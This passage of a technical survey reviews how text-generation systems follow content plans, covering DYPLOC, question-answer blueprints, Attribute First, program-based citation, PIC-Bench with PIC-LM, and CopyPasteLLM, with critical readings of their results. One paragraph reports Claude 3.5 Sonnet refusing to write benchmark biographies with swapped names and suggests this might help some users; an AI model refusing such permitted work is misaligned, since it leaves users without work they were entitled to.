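In the earlier two-item example, the item about deaths had a plan score of 0.9 and supplied 99% of the probability of "toll". Deleting that item lowers the probability from 0.272 to 0.02, so its natural logarithm falls by 2.6. If both items gave the same probability to a word such as "the", deleting the item about deaths would not change that word's probability, even though the item's plan score would still be 0.9.

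Adding up the drops over a sentence would separate the items that shaped it from those that only had a high score. The total would not measure accuracy, however. The police item would probably have a high total for the sentence that reversed the item's meaning.

### Changing an item to see whether the text follows

Intervention remains the strongest test of control. Besides deleting the climate reply's item about deaths, a person could replace *fossil fuel* with *tobacco* and check whether the reply blames a different industry. To change the order, the program could set an item's plan score to 1 for the opening sentence. Hua and colleagues report no such experiment. They did train versions without claims or entities, but those show what the system can learn without one of these inputs, rather than how the finished system responds when a person edits an item.

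Tests on other systems show why the result isn't obvious in advance. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to write an intermediate structure and then a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. For example, when grading a chemistry answer, a model marks each item in a rubric true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum. The researchers then edited the structure and asked for a new decision. On three of the four tasks, the decisions matched the structure both before and after the edit about 18 to 23 percentage points less often, on average, than the original decision matched the original structure.

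The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop, on a task that involves predicting a short program's output. Its answers matched its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models can work out the answer directly from the program and so don't need the trace. When the models passed the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, most of the problem disappeared.

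DYPLOC resembles the version with the tool in one respect. The program applies the plan scores, and a component that receives one item has no access to the others, so deleting an item reliably removes that input. BART's use of the items it receives is still learned, and a larger model with more knowledge of climate change might generate text about the death toll anyway.

A good test also needs controls, because any change to the input can alter the text. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) used several controls to test a system that writes a "preplan" before it plans and solves a mathematics problem. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy when the majority answer from 16 attempts is taken as its answer.

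| Preplan | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2% |
| Same sentences, shuffled | 96.4% |
| Placeholder without content | 94.2% |
| From a different problem | 46.8% |

Performance collapsed when the model was given a preplan from another problem, which shows that the preplan affects the output and that a wrong one can do harm. Replacing the preplan with an empty placeholder lowered the score by only three points, which shows that the model hardly needs it. A test of DYPLOC could use the same controls, with an empty item and an item from an unrelated post. Shuffling the preplans made little difference, but shuffling a content plan should change the text, because the plan is supposed to control order as well.

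Judging the outcome would be harder than in mathematics, because an item with four concepts allows many good sentences, while a rubric implies exactly one grade. DYPLOC also bases each sentence on the previous ones, so editing an early item may legitimately change the wording of everything after it. People would have to compare the points made in the two texts without being told which item had changed.

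The edits should include corrections as well as deliberate errors. Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one, and a human editor would mostly want to fix errors. For DYPLOC, a test could give an item a wrong date or name, generate the text, then correct the item, generate the text again, and check whether it has the correct date or name.

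## Plans a reader can read and edit: question-answer blueprints and selected source passages

Some systems write their plans in ordinary language, either as questions and answers or as passages picked from the sources. A person can read and edit these plans more easily than DYPLOC's plan scores, and researchers have measured how some edits change the generated text.

### Making a blueprint from a finished text

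In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) plan a text as an ordered list of questions and answers, which they call a blueprint. The questions determine what the text covers and in what order. For a short entry on the Shelby Mustang, one question is when Ford introduced the fifth generation of the Mustang, and the answer is 2005.

No dataset came with blueprints, so the researchers generated them from the reference texts:

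1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the text as possible answers, and a language model writes a question for each.
2. Another model answers each question from the text, and the program discards any question that gets a different answer. One question about the last year in which Shelby American built the car failed because it came with the answer 1970, while the text gives 1968.
3. The program splits the text into short claims and keeps at most one question per claim. It prefers the question whose answer comes last, since new information tends to come late in a clause.
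4. It then repeatedly picks the pair that shares the most words with the part of the text not yet covered, and finally sorts the chosen pairs by where their answers appear.

For the Mustang entry, this reduced 18 pairs to four. These blueprints serve only as training examples. At test time the model writes its own from the source documents, so the main results, unlike DYPLOC's, don't depend on oracle plans.

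### One plan for the whole text, or one per sentence

In the global variant, a single network writes the whole blueprint $b$ and then continues with the text $s$. It can draw on the source documents $d$ throughout:

$$p(b, s \mid d) = p(b \mid d)\; p(s \mid b, d)$$

The iterative variant plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next:

$$p(b, s \mid d) = \prod_i p(b_i \mid s_{<i}, d)\; p(s_i \mid b_i, s_{<i}, d)$$

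This resembles SeqPlan's alternation on the sports reports, except that the network receives the earlier sentences as input but not the earlier questions. That may be why its plans are repetitive. On one dataset, judges called 40% of its question-answer pairs redundant.

All variants use the 3-billion-parameter version of LongT5, an encoder-decoder for long inputs. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned without blueprints. Narayan and colleagues tested the variants on three tasks: answering search queries from web pages (AQuaMuSe), writing the opening of a Wikipedia article from web pages (WikiCatSum), and summarizing a television episode from its transcript (SummScreen-FD). The reference texts average 114 to 127 words, so the outputs are again a paragraph or two long.

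In the table, "overlap" is a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words. The next two columns measure how well the text answers the questions in the reference blueprint and in the model's own blueprint. "Faithful" is the share of sentences that a classifier labeled as following from the input.

| Task | System | Overlap | Reference questions | Own questions | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
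| Search queries | LongT5 | 61.4 | 39.2 | – | 82.5% |
| | Global | 59.0 | 34.6 | 69.5 | 83.6% |
| | Iterative | 56.5 | 36.0 | 69.4 | 84.8% |
| Wikipedia | LongT5 | 41.0 | 23.0 | – | 56.1% |
| | Global | 39.8 | 19.2 | 82.9 | 60.6% |
| | Iterative | 39.5 | 18.8 | 80.4 | 64.4% |
| Television | LongT5 | 31.2 | 7.6 | – | 8.4% |
| | Global | 28.2 | 6.1 | 54.5 | 8.5% |
| | Iterative | 29.9 | 7.6 | 70.8 | 20.8% |

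On every task, the iterative variant was more faithful than plain LongT5, by 2 to 12 points, but overlapped less with the reference. LongT5 did at least as well as either variant on the reference questions in all three tasks, so these scores don't support Narayan and colleagues' conclusion that blueprint models are also more informative.

The global variant's weak results on television may be due more to the decoder's output limit than to how the variant plans. The decoder could write at most 512 tokens, but a television summary and its blueprint average 598 words together.

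Judges didn't generally prefer the planned texts. For search queries, they ranked LongT5's answer best 49% of the time and the iterative variant's 30%, a significant difference. For television, the figures were 42% and 44%.

A two-stage version, in which one model wrote the blueprint and another wrote the text from the blueprint and the documents, did much worse. On search queries, its overlap was 46.3 and only 61.4% of its sentences were faithful. Another variant planned with only a list of answers and produced the questions in a separate run, so the questions look like part of the plan but the text was not written from them. This variant had more overlap than LongT5 on two tasks, but judges found that 63% of its question-answer pairs on the television task were missing from the text.

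The judges' results were much better for the other variants. The iterative texts left out 3 to 12% of their question-answer pairs, depending on the task, and contradicted about 3%. Some of these failures are errors in the questions or the judging, because 2 to 5% of pairs were judged to be missing even from human-written texts whose blueprints were made from those same texts.

### Editing the questions

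Because the text comes after the blueprint, a person can edit the blueprint and have the model rewrite the text. In one example, the global variant answered a query about bulldogs with the garbled claim that a breed "once existed but is no extinct". After the researchers corrected the first question and replaced the second with one about the dog's original purpose, the model wrote that the breed is extinct and that people bred it for fighting.

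Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023), in *Text-Blueprint*, built a web page for such edits. Users can switch questions off, and in one version they can add their own. For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the first question-answer pair was wrong. An automatic filter would probably have missed it because its answer appeared in the sources. When the user removed that pair, the error disappeared from the text. These examples were selected, and Huot and colleagues left measuring the effect of human edits to future work.

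Narayan and colleagues measured one automatic edit, in which a program deletes every question-answer pair whose question can't be answered from the input. Faithfulness rose for every variant on every task, but some content was lost. For the global variant on Wikipedia articles, faithfulness rose from 60.6% to 64.4%, while overlap fell from 39.8 to 37.4.

### Deleting questions in a system that cites

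*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) repeats this edit in a model that also cites its sources. The model's blueprints contain only questions, one for each sentence. In the *abstractive* version, the model generates the questions itself. In the *extractive* version, a separate model first lists questions that each source passage answers, and the main model copies some of them into its plan.

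They applied the edit to the abstractive version on search queries. Citation support, called AutoAIS in the literature, is the share of cited sentences that a classifier judges to follow from the passages they cite.

| Measure | Full blueprint | Unanswerable questions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | 74.16 | 81.25 |
| Sentences that follow from the input | 88.05 | 89.45 |
| Questions answered by the cited passages | 92.27 | 93.08 |
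| Overlap with the reference | 63.49 | 63.12 |

Deleting questions from the plan raised citation support by 7.09 points and barely changed the other measures. This is good evidence that the plan affects the text, since the deletions would have made no such difference if the model had not used its plan.

It is weaker evidence that the remaining sentences improved. The first column implies that no more than about 8% of the questions were unanswerable. Removing that share of the sentences, if all of them lacked support, would raise the score from 74.2 to about 80.4, so nearly all of the gain could come from leaving out unsupported sentences. Two controls would help settle this: deleting the same number of questions at random, and deleting unsupported sentences from the finished text without using a plan.

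Fierro and colleagues also checked how often the text answered the questions in its own blueprint. When they tested the questions against individual sentences, the abstractive version answered 93.6% and the extractive version 80.0%. But the extractive version had better citations. On 50 queries, people judged 58.3% of its cited sentences fully supported, compared with 49.4% for the abstractive version and 46.9% for the same network without a plan. Following a plan more closely evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate citation. The classifier had put all three systems between 72 and 75%, so it overestimated support and missed most of the difference between them.

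In the extractive version, each question comes from a known passage, so a program could infer the citations from the plan alone. Citations inferred this way supported 63.8% of sentences, compared with 74.4% when the model wrote citations in the text. A sentence can evidently draw on passages other than the one its question came from.

The abstractive version also did well on two sets of questions it had not been trained for. People found 88% of its cited sentences fully supported, compared with 77% for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but its answers were less often correct across a wider benchmark. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of planning, because Fierro and colleagues trained their model to cite and did not include a version without a plan.

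### Selecting the passages first

A blueprint question describes what a sentence should cover, but the reader still has to find the evidence. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, make the evidence itself the plan:

1. The model copies relevant passages, often shorter than a sentence, word for word from the source documents. A program locates each one and drops any it can't find.
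2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. It writes each sentence from its group $C_{i+1}$ and the sentences so far, according to $p(s_{i+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i, C_{i+1})$.

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence. In the version that Slobodkin and colleagues tested with people, Gemini Pro grouped the passages and wrote the sentences in a single response. They compared it with ALCE, a method that prompts the same model to cite whole documents as it writes. The tasks were summarizing several news articles and answering questions at length.

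| | Summaries, ALCE | Summaries, Attribute First | Answers, ALCE | Answers, Attribute First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference | 20.3 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 38.6 |
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 844 | 75 | 2,153 | 48 |
| Sentences without a citation | 3.4% | 1.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Fully supported, judged by people | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
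| Time to check | 47 s | 22 s | 59 s | 35 s |

Checking took 53% less time for summaries and 41% less for answers. Citations became more accurate for answers but less accurate for summaries, and answers were slightly less helpful (4.5 against 4.7). The judges' agreement on support was only fair, at 0.37, and the test sets were small, with 65 summaries and 45 questions.

The automatic scores for answers showed a far larger gap in citation support, 49.8% for ALCE against 89.3%. The human figures are more believable because the classifier behind the automatic scores can't take long inputs, as Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) note in *GenerationPrograms*. This limit would lower the score of a system that cites whole documents.

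The method takes about 50 seconds per summary, compared with 9 for ALCE. It also needs a capable model. When Slobodkin and colleagues fine-tuned a 447-million-parameter model for the separate steps, its overlap on answers fell from 32.2 without the plan to 24.7 with it.

Step 3 probably causes the lower accuracy on summaries. The writer receives the source documents with the selected passages marked, so it can also use text just outside its plan. Of 109 sentences that judges had marked as unsupported, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a selected passage or in the next one. A reader who opens the full document would usually find the detail, but would lose some of the time saved.

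### Passages that need their context

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a more serious problem. The researchers broke the output into single facts and rewrote each one to stand alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". They then themselves judged whether the selected passages supported each complete fact. The passages supported 54% of the facts in both summaries and answers, while the full source documents supported about 91%. The researchers examined only 20 examples per task for each method, so the figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be chance.

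A passage about "the president" may support a sentence about Obama, but only if the reader already knows which president the article means. The output was about as good as text written without attribution, so the weakness is that readers can't always verify it from the selected passages alone.

Newer models have similar trouble when they cite single sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answer questions from long documents. The models wrote and cited in one step, without a plan. The researchers varied the citable units from 1 to 32 sentences and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was usually best with units of four to eight sentences, and it was lower with single sentences in all 16 comparisons. Using the best unit size instead improved it by 2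 to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly changed whether the answers were correct.

Part of this improvement may come from the scoring. Precision is the share of cited units that contain something relevant, and a unit of eight sentences is more likely to qualify than a single sentence. Recall is calculated over the cited text as a whole, so it avoids this problem. If the finding also holds for planned text, Attribute First might work better if it selected short paragraphs, though checkers would have more to read. Better training is another option. A survey, *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), argues that prompting alone is unlikely to produce accurate fine-grained citations and describes FRONT, a method that trains a model to extract supporting quotes first.

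### Plans that a program carries out

Both the blueprint models and Attribute First give the writing model access to the source documents, so it can always depart from the plan. Wan and colleagues' system removes most of that opportunity. GPT-4o reads the sources and writes a short Python program for each sentence of the output. The program specifies which source sentences to paraphrase, compress, merge or extract. It can also include an instruction, such as which aspect of two merged sentences to stress. A separate call to the model then carries out each step on the specified sentences, which become the citations.

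The table compares this with GPT-4o citing individual sentences as it writes. The citation score combines precision and recall.

| Task | Answer quality, direct | Answer quality, program | Citations, direct | Citations, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (expected answers found) | 42.3 | 41.0 | 54.2 | 79.4 |
| Long answers (overlap) | 39.9 | 32.3 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Summaries (overlap) | 20.0 | 19.3 | 55.2 | 90.0 |

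Every sentence from a program has a citation by construction, whereas the direct method left 16 to 36% of sentences without one. This probably explains part of the gain. Wan and colleagues call the loss in answer quality minor, which is fair for two of the tasks, but on long answers the loss was 7.6 points. They report a smaller drop under human evaluation and stronger automatic measures.

A reader can check each step of such a plan by asking whether the merged sentence follows from the two that went into it. Wan and colleagues automated this check and had the model redo any step that failed. For long answers, only 4.5% of the steps needed repair. The citation score rose from 82.8 to 85.5, and answer quality stayed the same. When they instead picked the best-supported of five complete responses from the direct method, that method's citation score reached 69.3, but its answer quality fell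 from 39.9 to 36.3.

A person could make the same kind of repair by changing a sentence number or an instruction and rerunning that step, without changing the rest of the text. But the prose may connect less well, because each step works from its own source sentences. When Slobodkin and colleagues hid the preceding text from their writer, about 30% of 113 sentences were less cohesive, mostly because they repeated full names and facts that the reader already had.

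## Keeping current models to supplied facts: claim lists and trained copying

Blueprints and sentence programs put a written plan between the sources and the text. A simpler approach is to give a large model a list of facts, tell it to use them, and rely on attention for the rest. In 2025, one group measured how well this works and trained a model to keep to the list. Another group trained models to copy more of their wording from the source.

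### Every claim on the list and no others

In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025; not the VOLTBench team) give a model an instruction and a list of short claims that each make sense alone. In the *full* task, the model must state every claim on the list and no others. In the *partial* task, it may leave claims out but still must not add any.

PIC-Bench has about 1,200 requests for texts such as biographies, answers to history questions and news summaries. In the full task, the lists average between 12 and 51 claims, depending on the dataset. A program extracted the claims from an existing answer to each request, so each list is an oracle plan. Using an oracle plan inflates these scores less than it would inflate BLEU, because the scoring compares the output with the list, not with the original answer's wording.

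GPT-4o mini does the scoring. It breaks the output into claims and checks each one against the list, then checks the list against the output. Let $C$ be the list, $C'$ the claims found in the output, and $s(x, S)$ equal 1 if the set $S$ supports claim $x$ and 0 if not. Precision, recall and their harmonic mean are:

$$P = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{x \in C'} s(x, C) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} s(x, C') \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

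One list in the benchmark concerns the artist Donald Featherstone. Suppose a model receives four claims from this list: Featherstone was born in Worcester, Massachusetts, created the plastic pink flamingo, won an Ig Nobel Prize and kept 57 plastic flamingos on the back lawn. The model's biography states the first three and adds that Featherstone studied in Boston and became rich. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. The partial task counts only precision, so a model can score well by writing little. A biography with a single correct claim would get a perfect score there, but an F1 of only 0.40 in the full task.

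### Results with attention alone

The table gives average scores. The last two rows show versions of Llama 3.1 8B that He and colleagues trained for the task.

| Model | Full task, F1 | Exactly the given claims | Partial task, precision | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7% | 73.6 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5 | 13.1% | 74.3 | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4 | 16.3% | 86.2 | 65.2% |
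| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9% | 90.2 | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuned on claim lists | 81.9 | 11.7% | 87.6 | 57.8% |
| PIC-LM (with preference training) | 91.0 | 28.0% | 93.3 | 52.9% |

GPT-4o, the best of the 2024 models, stated all the given claims and no others in fewer than 30% of its full-task outputs. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to only 30.4%. An output that only omits a claim also fails, so He et al. overstate the problem when they describe this as hallucination in over 70% of outputs.

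The length of the lists explains much of the failure rate. A model with an independent 95% chance of handling each claim correctly would get everything right on about 7.5% of lists with 50 claims and about half of lists with 13. GPT-4o's rates were 7.7% on the longest lists and 47% on the two datasets with the shortest. Errors by the checker, GPT-4o mini, can also make a correct text fail. If 1% of its judgments were wrong, a flawless text based on 50 claims, which needs about 100 judgments, would pass only 37% of the time. F1 is a better measure of how well a model follows a list, while the exact-match rate measures how often a user could skip checking.

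Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low average comes largely from one dataset that swaps the names of famous people, so a list might credit the physicist James Clerk Maxwell with writing *War and Peace*. Claude usually refused to write such biographies and scored 1 out of 100, compared with 75 for GPT-4o. Refusing could frustrate a novelist but would help an encyclopedia editor avoid errors. He et al. score it as a failure because they assume that the user's list should override the model's existing knowledge, an assumption they admit is extreme.

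It is unclear how 2026 models would score on PIC-Bench. The closest evidence comes from *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026), which asks models to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when to change tyres. A program derives the relevant facts from timing data, so the test can measure omissions as well as errors. On English prompts, six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a precision of 0.82 to 0.90 but a recall of 0.42 to 0.84. The prompt did not ask for every fact, which would excuse some omissions. But when Santillana told five of the models to state everything the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Grok 4.3's recall fell from 0.84 to 0.27.

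Oddly, asking for more facts produced far fewer. Santillana warns that when the claim extractor fails, the scoring can silently record facts as missing, and had to rescore some results because of this. The same error may explain part of the drop. The results with the ordinary prompt are more believable, and they suggest that newer models still leave out much of the information they are given unless asked to include it.

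### Training with claims removed

To improve control, He and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,400 examples whose answers closely matched their claim lists. They then taught it to prefer texts that fit the list, using pairs of answers that a program can make without human ratings:

1. Take an instruction, a list of claims $C$ and a good answer $y$.
2. Remove some claims at random, leaving a shorter list $C_s$.
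3. Have the fine-tuned model write a new answer, $y_s$, from the shorter list.
4. Use either $C$ as the input, with $y$ as the better answer because $y_s$ omits claims, or $C_s$ as the input, with $y_s$ as the better answer because $y$ contains claims that are no longer on the list.

The long answer is right for one list and wrong for the other, so a model has to compare the text with the list and can't succeed by always preferring longer or shorter texts. The trained model's F1 was 88.5 when every pair used the full list, 85.9 when every pair used the shorter list, and 90.3 with a random mixture. He et al. instead chose between the two lists for each example by estimating whether the shorter answer still met the request, which raised F1 slightly, to 91.0.

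The training method is a version of direct preference optimization. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy from before this stage, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ the better and worse answers to input $x$. Training minimizes:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the model, compared with the frozen copy, gives the better answer more probability relative to the worse one. Dividing by the answers' lengths keeps long answers from dominating. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts.

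The finished model, PIC-LM, raised F1 from 69.1 to 91.0, about level with GPT-4o. Over two fifths of that gain came from the biographies with swapped names, where the original Llama scored 23.7, but the average on the other five datasets still rose from 78 to 93. On the partial task, preference training raised precision but reduced the share of outputs with no additions from 57.8% to 52.9%.

PIC-LM has no planner, so training alone can give a model much better control over content. However, the claim list is part of a plan, because it determines exactly which content to include. The model still has to decide the order of the claims and how they relate, and the scores measure neither. He and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that just joins the claims together. Its texts satisfy the full task perfectly, but a judge model gave them 2.01 out of 5 for following the instruction, against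 3.75 for the original Llama and 3.92 for PIC-LM. Training therefore didn't damage the model's general ability to follow instructions, although PIC-LM had trouble keeping summaries to 20 to 25 words.

### PIC-LM inside larger systems

Claim lists are rarely perfect in practice, so He and colleagues also tested PIC-LM with claims that another system had found. For ambiguous questions with several correct answers, a program retrieved five Wikipedia passages and split them into claims. PIC-LM's responses contained 61.5% of the expected answers, compared with 52.5% for the original Llama and 56.2% for the next best method, which adjusts token probabilities to favour the context. But the prompt told the models to use the claims verbatim and the measure counts only exact wording, which favours a model trained to stay close to its list. When the models received whole passages instead of claims,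 PIC-LM was only slightly ahead.

In another test, Llama 3.3 70B named people born in a given city and checked each name by asking itself separate questions. A smaller model then wrote the response from the claims that passed. When PIC-LM wrote the response, 86.0% of the claims were correct, compared with 65.9% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral 8B, a model of the same size that also lacked PIC-LM's training, reached 83.7%, which is well within the margin of error of PIC-LM's score. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the checked list, and Llama 3.1 8B was a poor choice for writing the response. PIC-LM had a clearer advantage on questions whose answers are long lists of names. Its F1 was 22.6, compared with 13.5 for the original Llama and 18.6 for the best of the other systems.

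Santillana's small models show that training can produce a narrower kind of control. After fine-tuning on explanations made from fixed templates, a model with 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.98 on Formula 1 data, a higher score than any of the large models. Like the basketball templates, the explanations state the same kinds of facts each time. Santillana warns that the model may have learned to imitate them and could do worse on other requests.

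### Training models to copy

PIC-LM can reword a claim, and any rewording may introduce an error. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, try to avoid this by having models answer questions largely in the words of their sources. Their training makes copied wording more probable without changing the network, whereas pointer-generator networks had a built-in copy mechanism.

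They measure copying in two ways. If $A$ is the answer and $f$ stands for each fragment that also occurs in the source, coverage $\kappa$ and density $\delta$ are:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f| \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

A ten-word answer with copied fragments of six and two words has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 4.0. If it contained eight separate copied words instead, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would fall to 0.8. Even an ordinary answer has substantial coverage, because common words such as "the" count as fragments.

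The idea came from a dataset in which six models had answered 839 questions from supplied passages, with unsupported words already marked. Models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. The comparison covers only six models, which differ in many other ways, and Long and colleagues show the pattern in a chart without giving a coefficient. Part of the relationship also follows from how the two things are measured, since a word copied in context is unlikely to count as unsupported.

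They wrote three prompting methods that produce answers with a lot of copying:

- *CP-Order* has the model extract relevant sentences word for word and then list their numbers in the best order. A program joins them.
- *CP-Link* does the same but adds transitions of up to 15 words.
- *CP-Refine* has the model write an answer freely. The model then reviews the answer and revises it for up to five rounds, until it copies enough.

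The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3, averaged over three datasets. "Faithful" combines two automatic checkers. "False links" is a rating from another model's pairwise comparisons, and higher means fewer unsupported connections between facts.

| Method | Faithful | Perplexity | False links (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use only the source | 71.9 | 42.6 | 1,491 |
| Told to cite sentences | 74.6 | 31.3 | 1,477 |
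| CP-Order | 91.0 | 40.3 | 1,575 |
| CP-Link | 80.5 | 32.8 | 1,362 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 26.1 | 1,595 |

The faithfulness scores favour copying, because a copied sentence follows from the identical sentence in the source. The last column, which rates false links, is more informative. CP-Link copies whole sentences but got the worst rating there on all three datasets, with both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. A transition such as "as a result" can join two true sentences into a false claim. PAIR's forced phrases had the same weakness.

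### From prompts to a trained model

Long and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 answer each training question six times, once with each of the three copying prompts and three ordinary ones. Automatic filters removed weak candidates, and a model judge picked the best copied answer. They then trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, using that answer as the preferred one in each pair. This took only 365 questions, compared with 18,000 training examples for the strongest competing method, Context-DPO. But each question yields about five pairs, and a model far larger than the ones being trained wrote the answers.

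The main test, FaithEval, gives the model passages that contradict common knowledge and counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the passage. The trained model, CopyPasteLLM, scored 92.8% when based on Llama 3 8B, against 80.2% for Context-DPO. Based on Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 92.6%, a lead of 24.5 points, but that comparison was with a prompting method and a decoding method, neither of which involved fine-tuning. FaithEval also supplied 241 of the training questions, about two thirds of the total. Long and colleagues left those out of the test, but CopyPasteLLM had still been trained on the same kind of question.

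ConFiQA is a fairer test because CopyPasteLLM was not trained on it. On its hardest questions, where every reasoning step contradicts common knowledge, CopyPasteLLM based on Llama 3 8B scored 86.8%, compared with 81.4% for the best rival that was also not trained on ConFiQA. The method also helps when the source is right. With unaltered passages, average accuracy on the two harder sets of questions rose from 84.5% for the original models to 94.4%.

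This training rewards correct answers as well as copying. When the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. In an ablation without these additions, accuracy often fell close to that of the original model. Replacing the copied responses with ordinary ones also lowered accuracy, though by less. Copying therefore appears to help, but much of the gain depends on showing the model which answer is correct.

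In these accuracy tests, the model picks one option from a short list. The results show that CopyPasteLLM's answers follow the passage it is given, but they provide little evidence about how it would write several paragraphs from many facts.

### Why copying might work

Long and colleagues suggest that training makes the model rely less on what it learned in pre-training, without changing how it represents the supplied passage. To test this, they ran the model with and without the passage and looked at the most probable words at each step. They counted a word as coming from the passage if it appeared there, and from memory if it appeared in the answer written without the passage. Compared with the original model, CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to words from the passage, and gave it earlier in the response. In plots of the network's internal states, those linked to the passage were in almost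 the same place before and after training, while those linked to memory had moved.

The explanation is plausible, but a model trained to copy would favour words from the passage under almost any explanation. The plots are more specific evidence, although they reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

Long and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why copying, once started, tends to continue. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the latest word and make the word that followed it more likely. If an answer has just copied "the death toll" from a source that continues "is staggering", these heads make "is" more likely, and then "staggering". Each copied word thus directs attention back to the source, which makes words from the model's memory less likely. Long and colleagues present this as an interpretation and did not measure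 the heads.

### When copying goes wrong

A model that keeps to its source will repeat the source's mistakes. A high score on FaithEval means that the model follows false statements in its source. Long and colleagues warn that CopyPasteLLM may reproduce biased or incorrect material word for word. Similarly, He and colleagues warn that PIC-LM is more likely to write harmful content if the claim list contains it. Both models suit a system that checks its sources first, such as the one that verified birthplaces.

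Copying also doesn't ensure relevance. CoCoLex, a rival method that steers a model towards copying during decoding, took 99% of its words from the source, mostly in long passages, but with Llama 3 8B on FaithEval only 17.9% of its responses contained the expected answer. CopyPasteLLM took 84% of its words from the source, and 37.2% of its responses contained the answer.

Trained copying also helps less when no sentence in the source answers the question. On medical questions where experts had agreed on the answer, CopyPasteLLM raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 75% to 87%. Where experts had at first disagreed, accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and with Llama 3.1 8B it fell slightly. An argument often needs a conclusion that no source states, so it would probably resemble the questions on which experts first disagreed.

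The effect on readability depends on the model and the material. With Mistral 7B, CP-Order's average perplexity was 47, compared with 27 for the ordinary prompt. With DeepSeek-V3 the averages were similar, but on everyday questions CP-Order's perplexity was about twice as high. CP-Refine avoided most of this increase because it could adjust the wording around the copied parts.

### The missing comparison with a plan

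Given the four items of the climate-change reply as claims, PIC-LM should state all four but may phrase them loosely, whereas CopyPasteLLM should keep close to the source's wording but may use only two of them. With either model, a user can set the order only by asking for it in the prompt, and cannot see which item the model will use next.

Neither study compared its trained model with an explicit planner on the same task. He et al. compared theirs with ordinary models, a decoding method and a model trained to cite, while Long et al. compared theirs with other methods for making a model rely on its source. So it is unknown whether a plan would improve a model already trained to follow a list.

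The closest comparison is between two of Long and colleagues' prompts, CP-Order, which uses a numbered list of sentences as an explicit plan, and CP-Refine, which has no such plan. With DeepSeek-V3, CP-Refine was slightly less faithful but more fluent and more relevant to the question. But CP-Order also forbids any change of wording, so these differences may come from strict copying rather than planning. A study could separate the two by having the same model first arrange the claims in a PIC-Bench list into sentences, then write the text in its own words. People would then judge the order as well as the coverage.

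## Outlines and reasoning before writing in current models

PIC-LM and CopyPasteLLM work from material that a person or another program has already chosen, but a model asked for a novel or a market report has to decide on the content itself. It now usually writes down its decisions first, as an outline or a longer reasoning passage, and then writes the text with that plan still in its context. The global blueprints worked the same way.

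An outline written before the text is an explicit plan, but only attention connects it to the text. When writing chapter 12, for example, the model can draw on any part of the outline, whereas hard selection would limit it to the entry for that chapter. No rule requires the model to copy words from that entry into the chapter.

### From Plan-and-Write to LongWriter

Plan-and-Write (2019) split story generation into a planning phase and a writing phase (Song, *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, 2026). Re3 (2022) prompted a language model repeatedly to keep longer stories coherent, and DOC (2023) used more detailed outlines. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) argues that in these systems an early logical mistake can spread to everything that follows, and that a rigid outline makes it hard to revise a story without rewriting much of it.

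LongWriter (2024) used plans mainly to produce longer texts. Its pipeline planned the structure and a word count for each paragraph, then wrote the paragraphs in order. According to *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen et al., 2025), this extended GPT-4o's output to 20,000 words. LongWriter's developers then fine-tuned smaller models, including the LongWriter-8B discussed earlier, on texts produced this way. The fine-tuned models don't write a plan themselves.

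### One base model, with and without thinking

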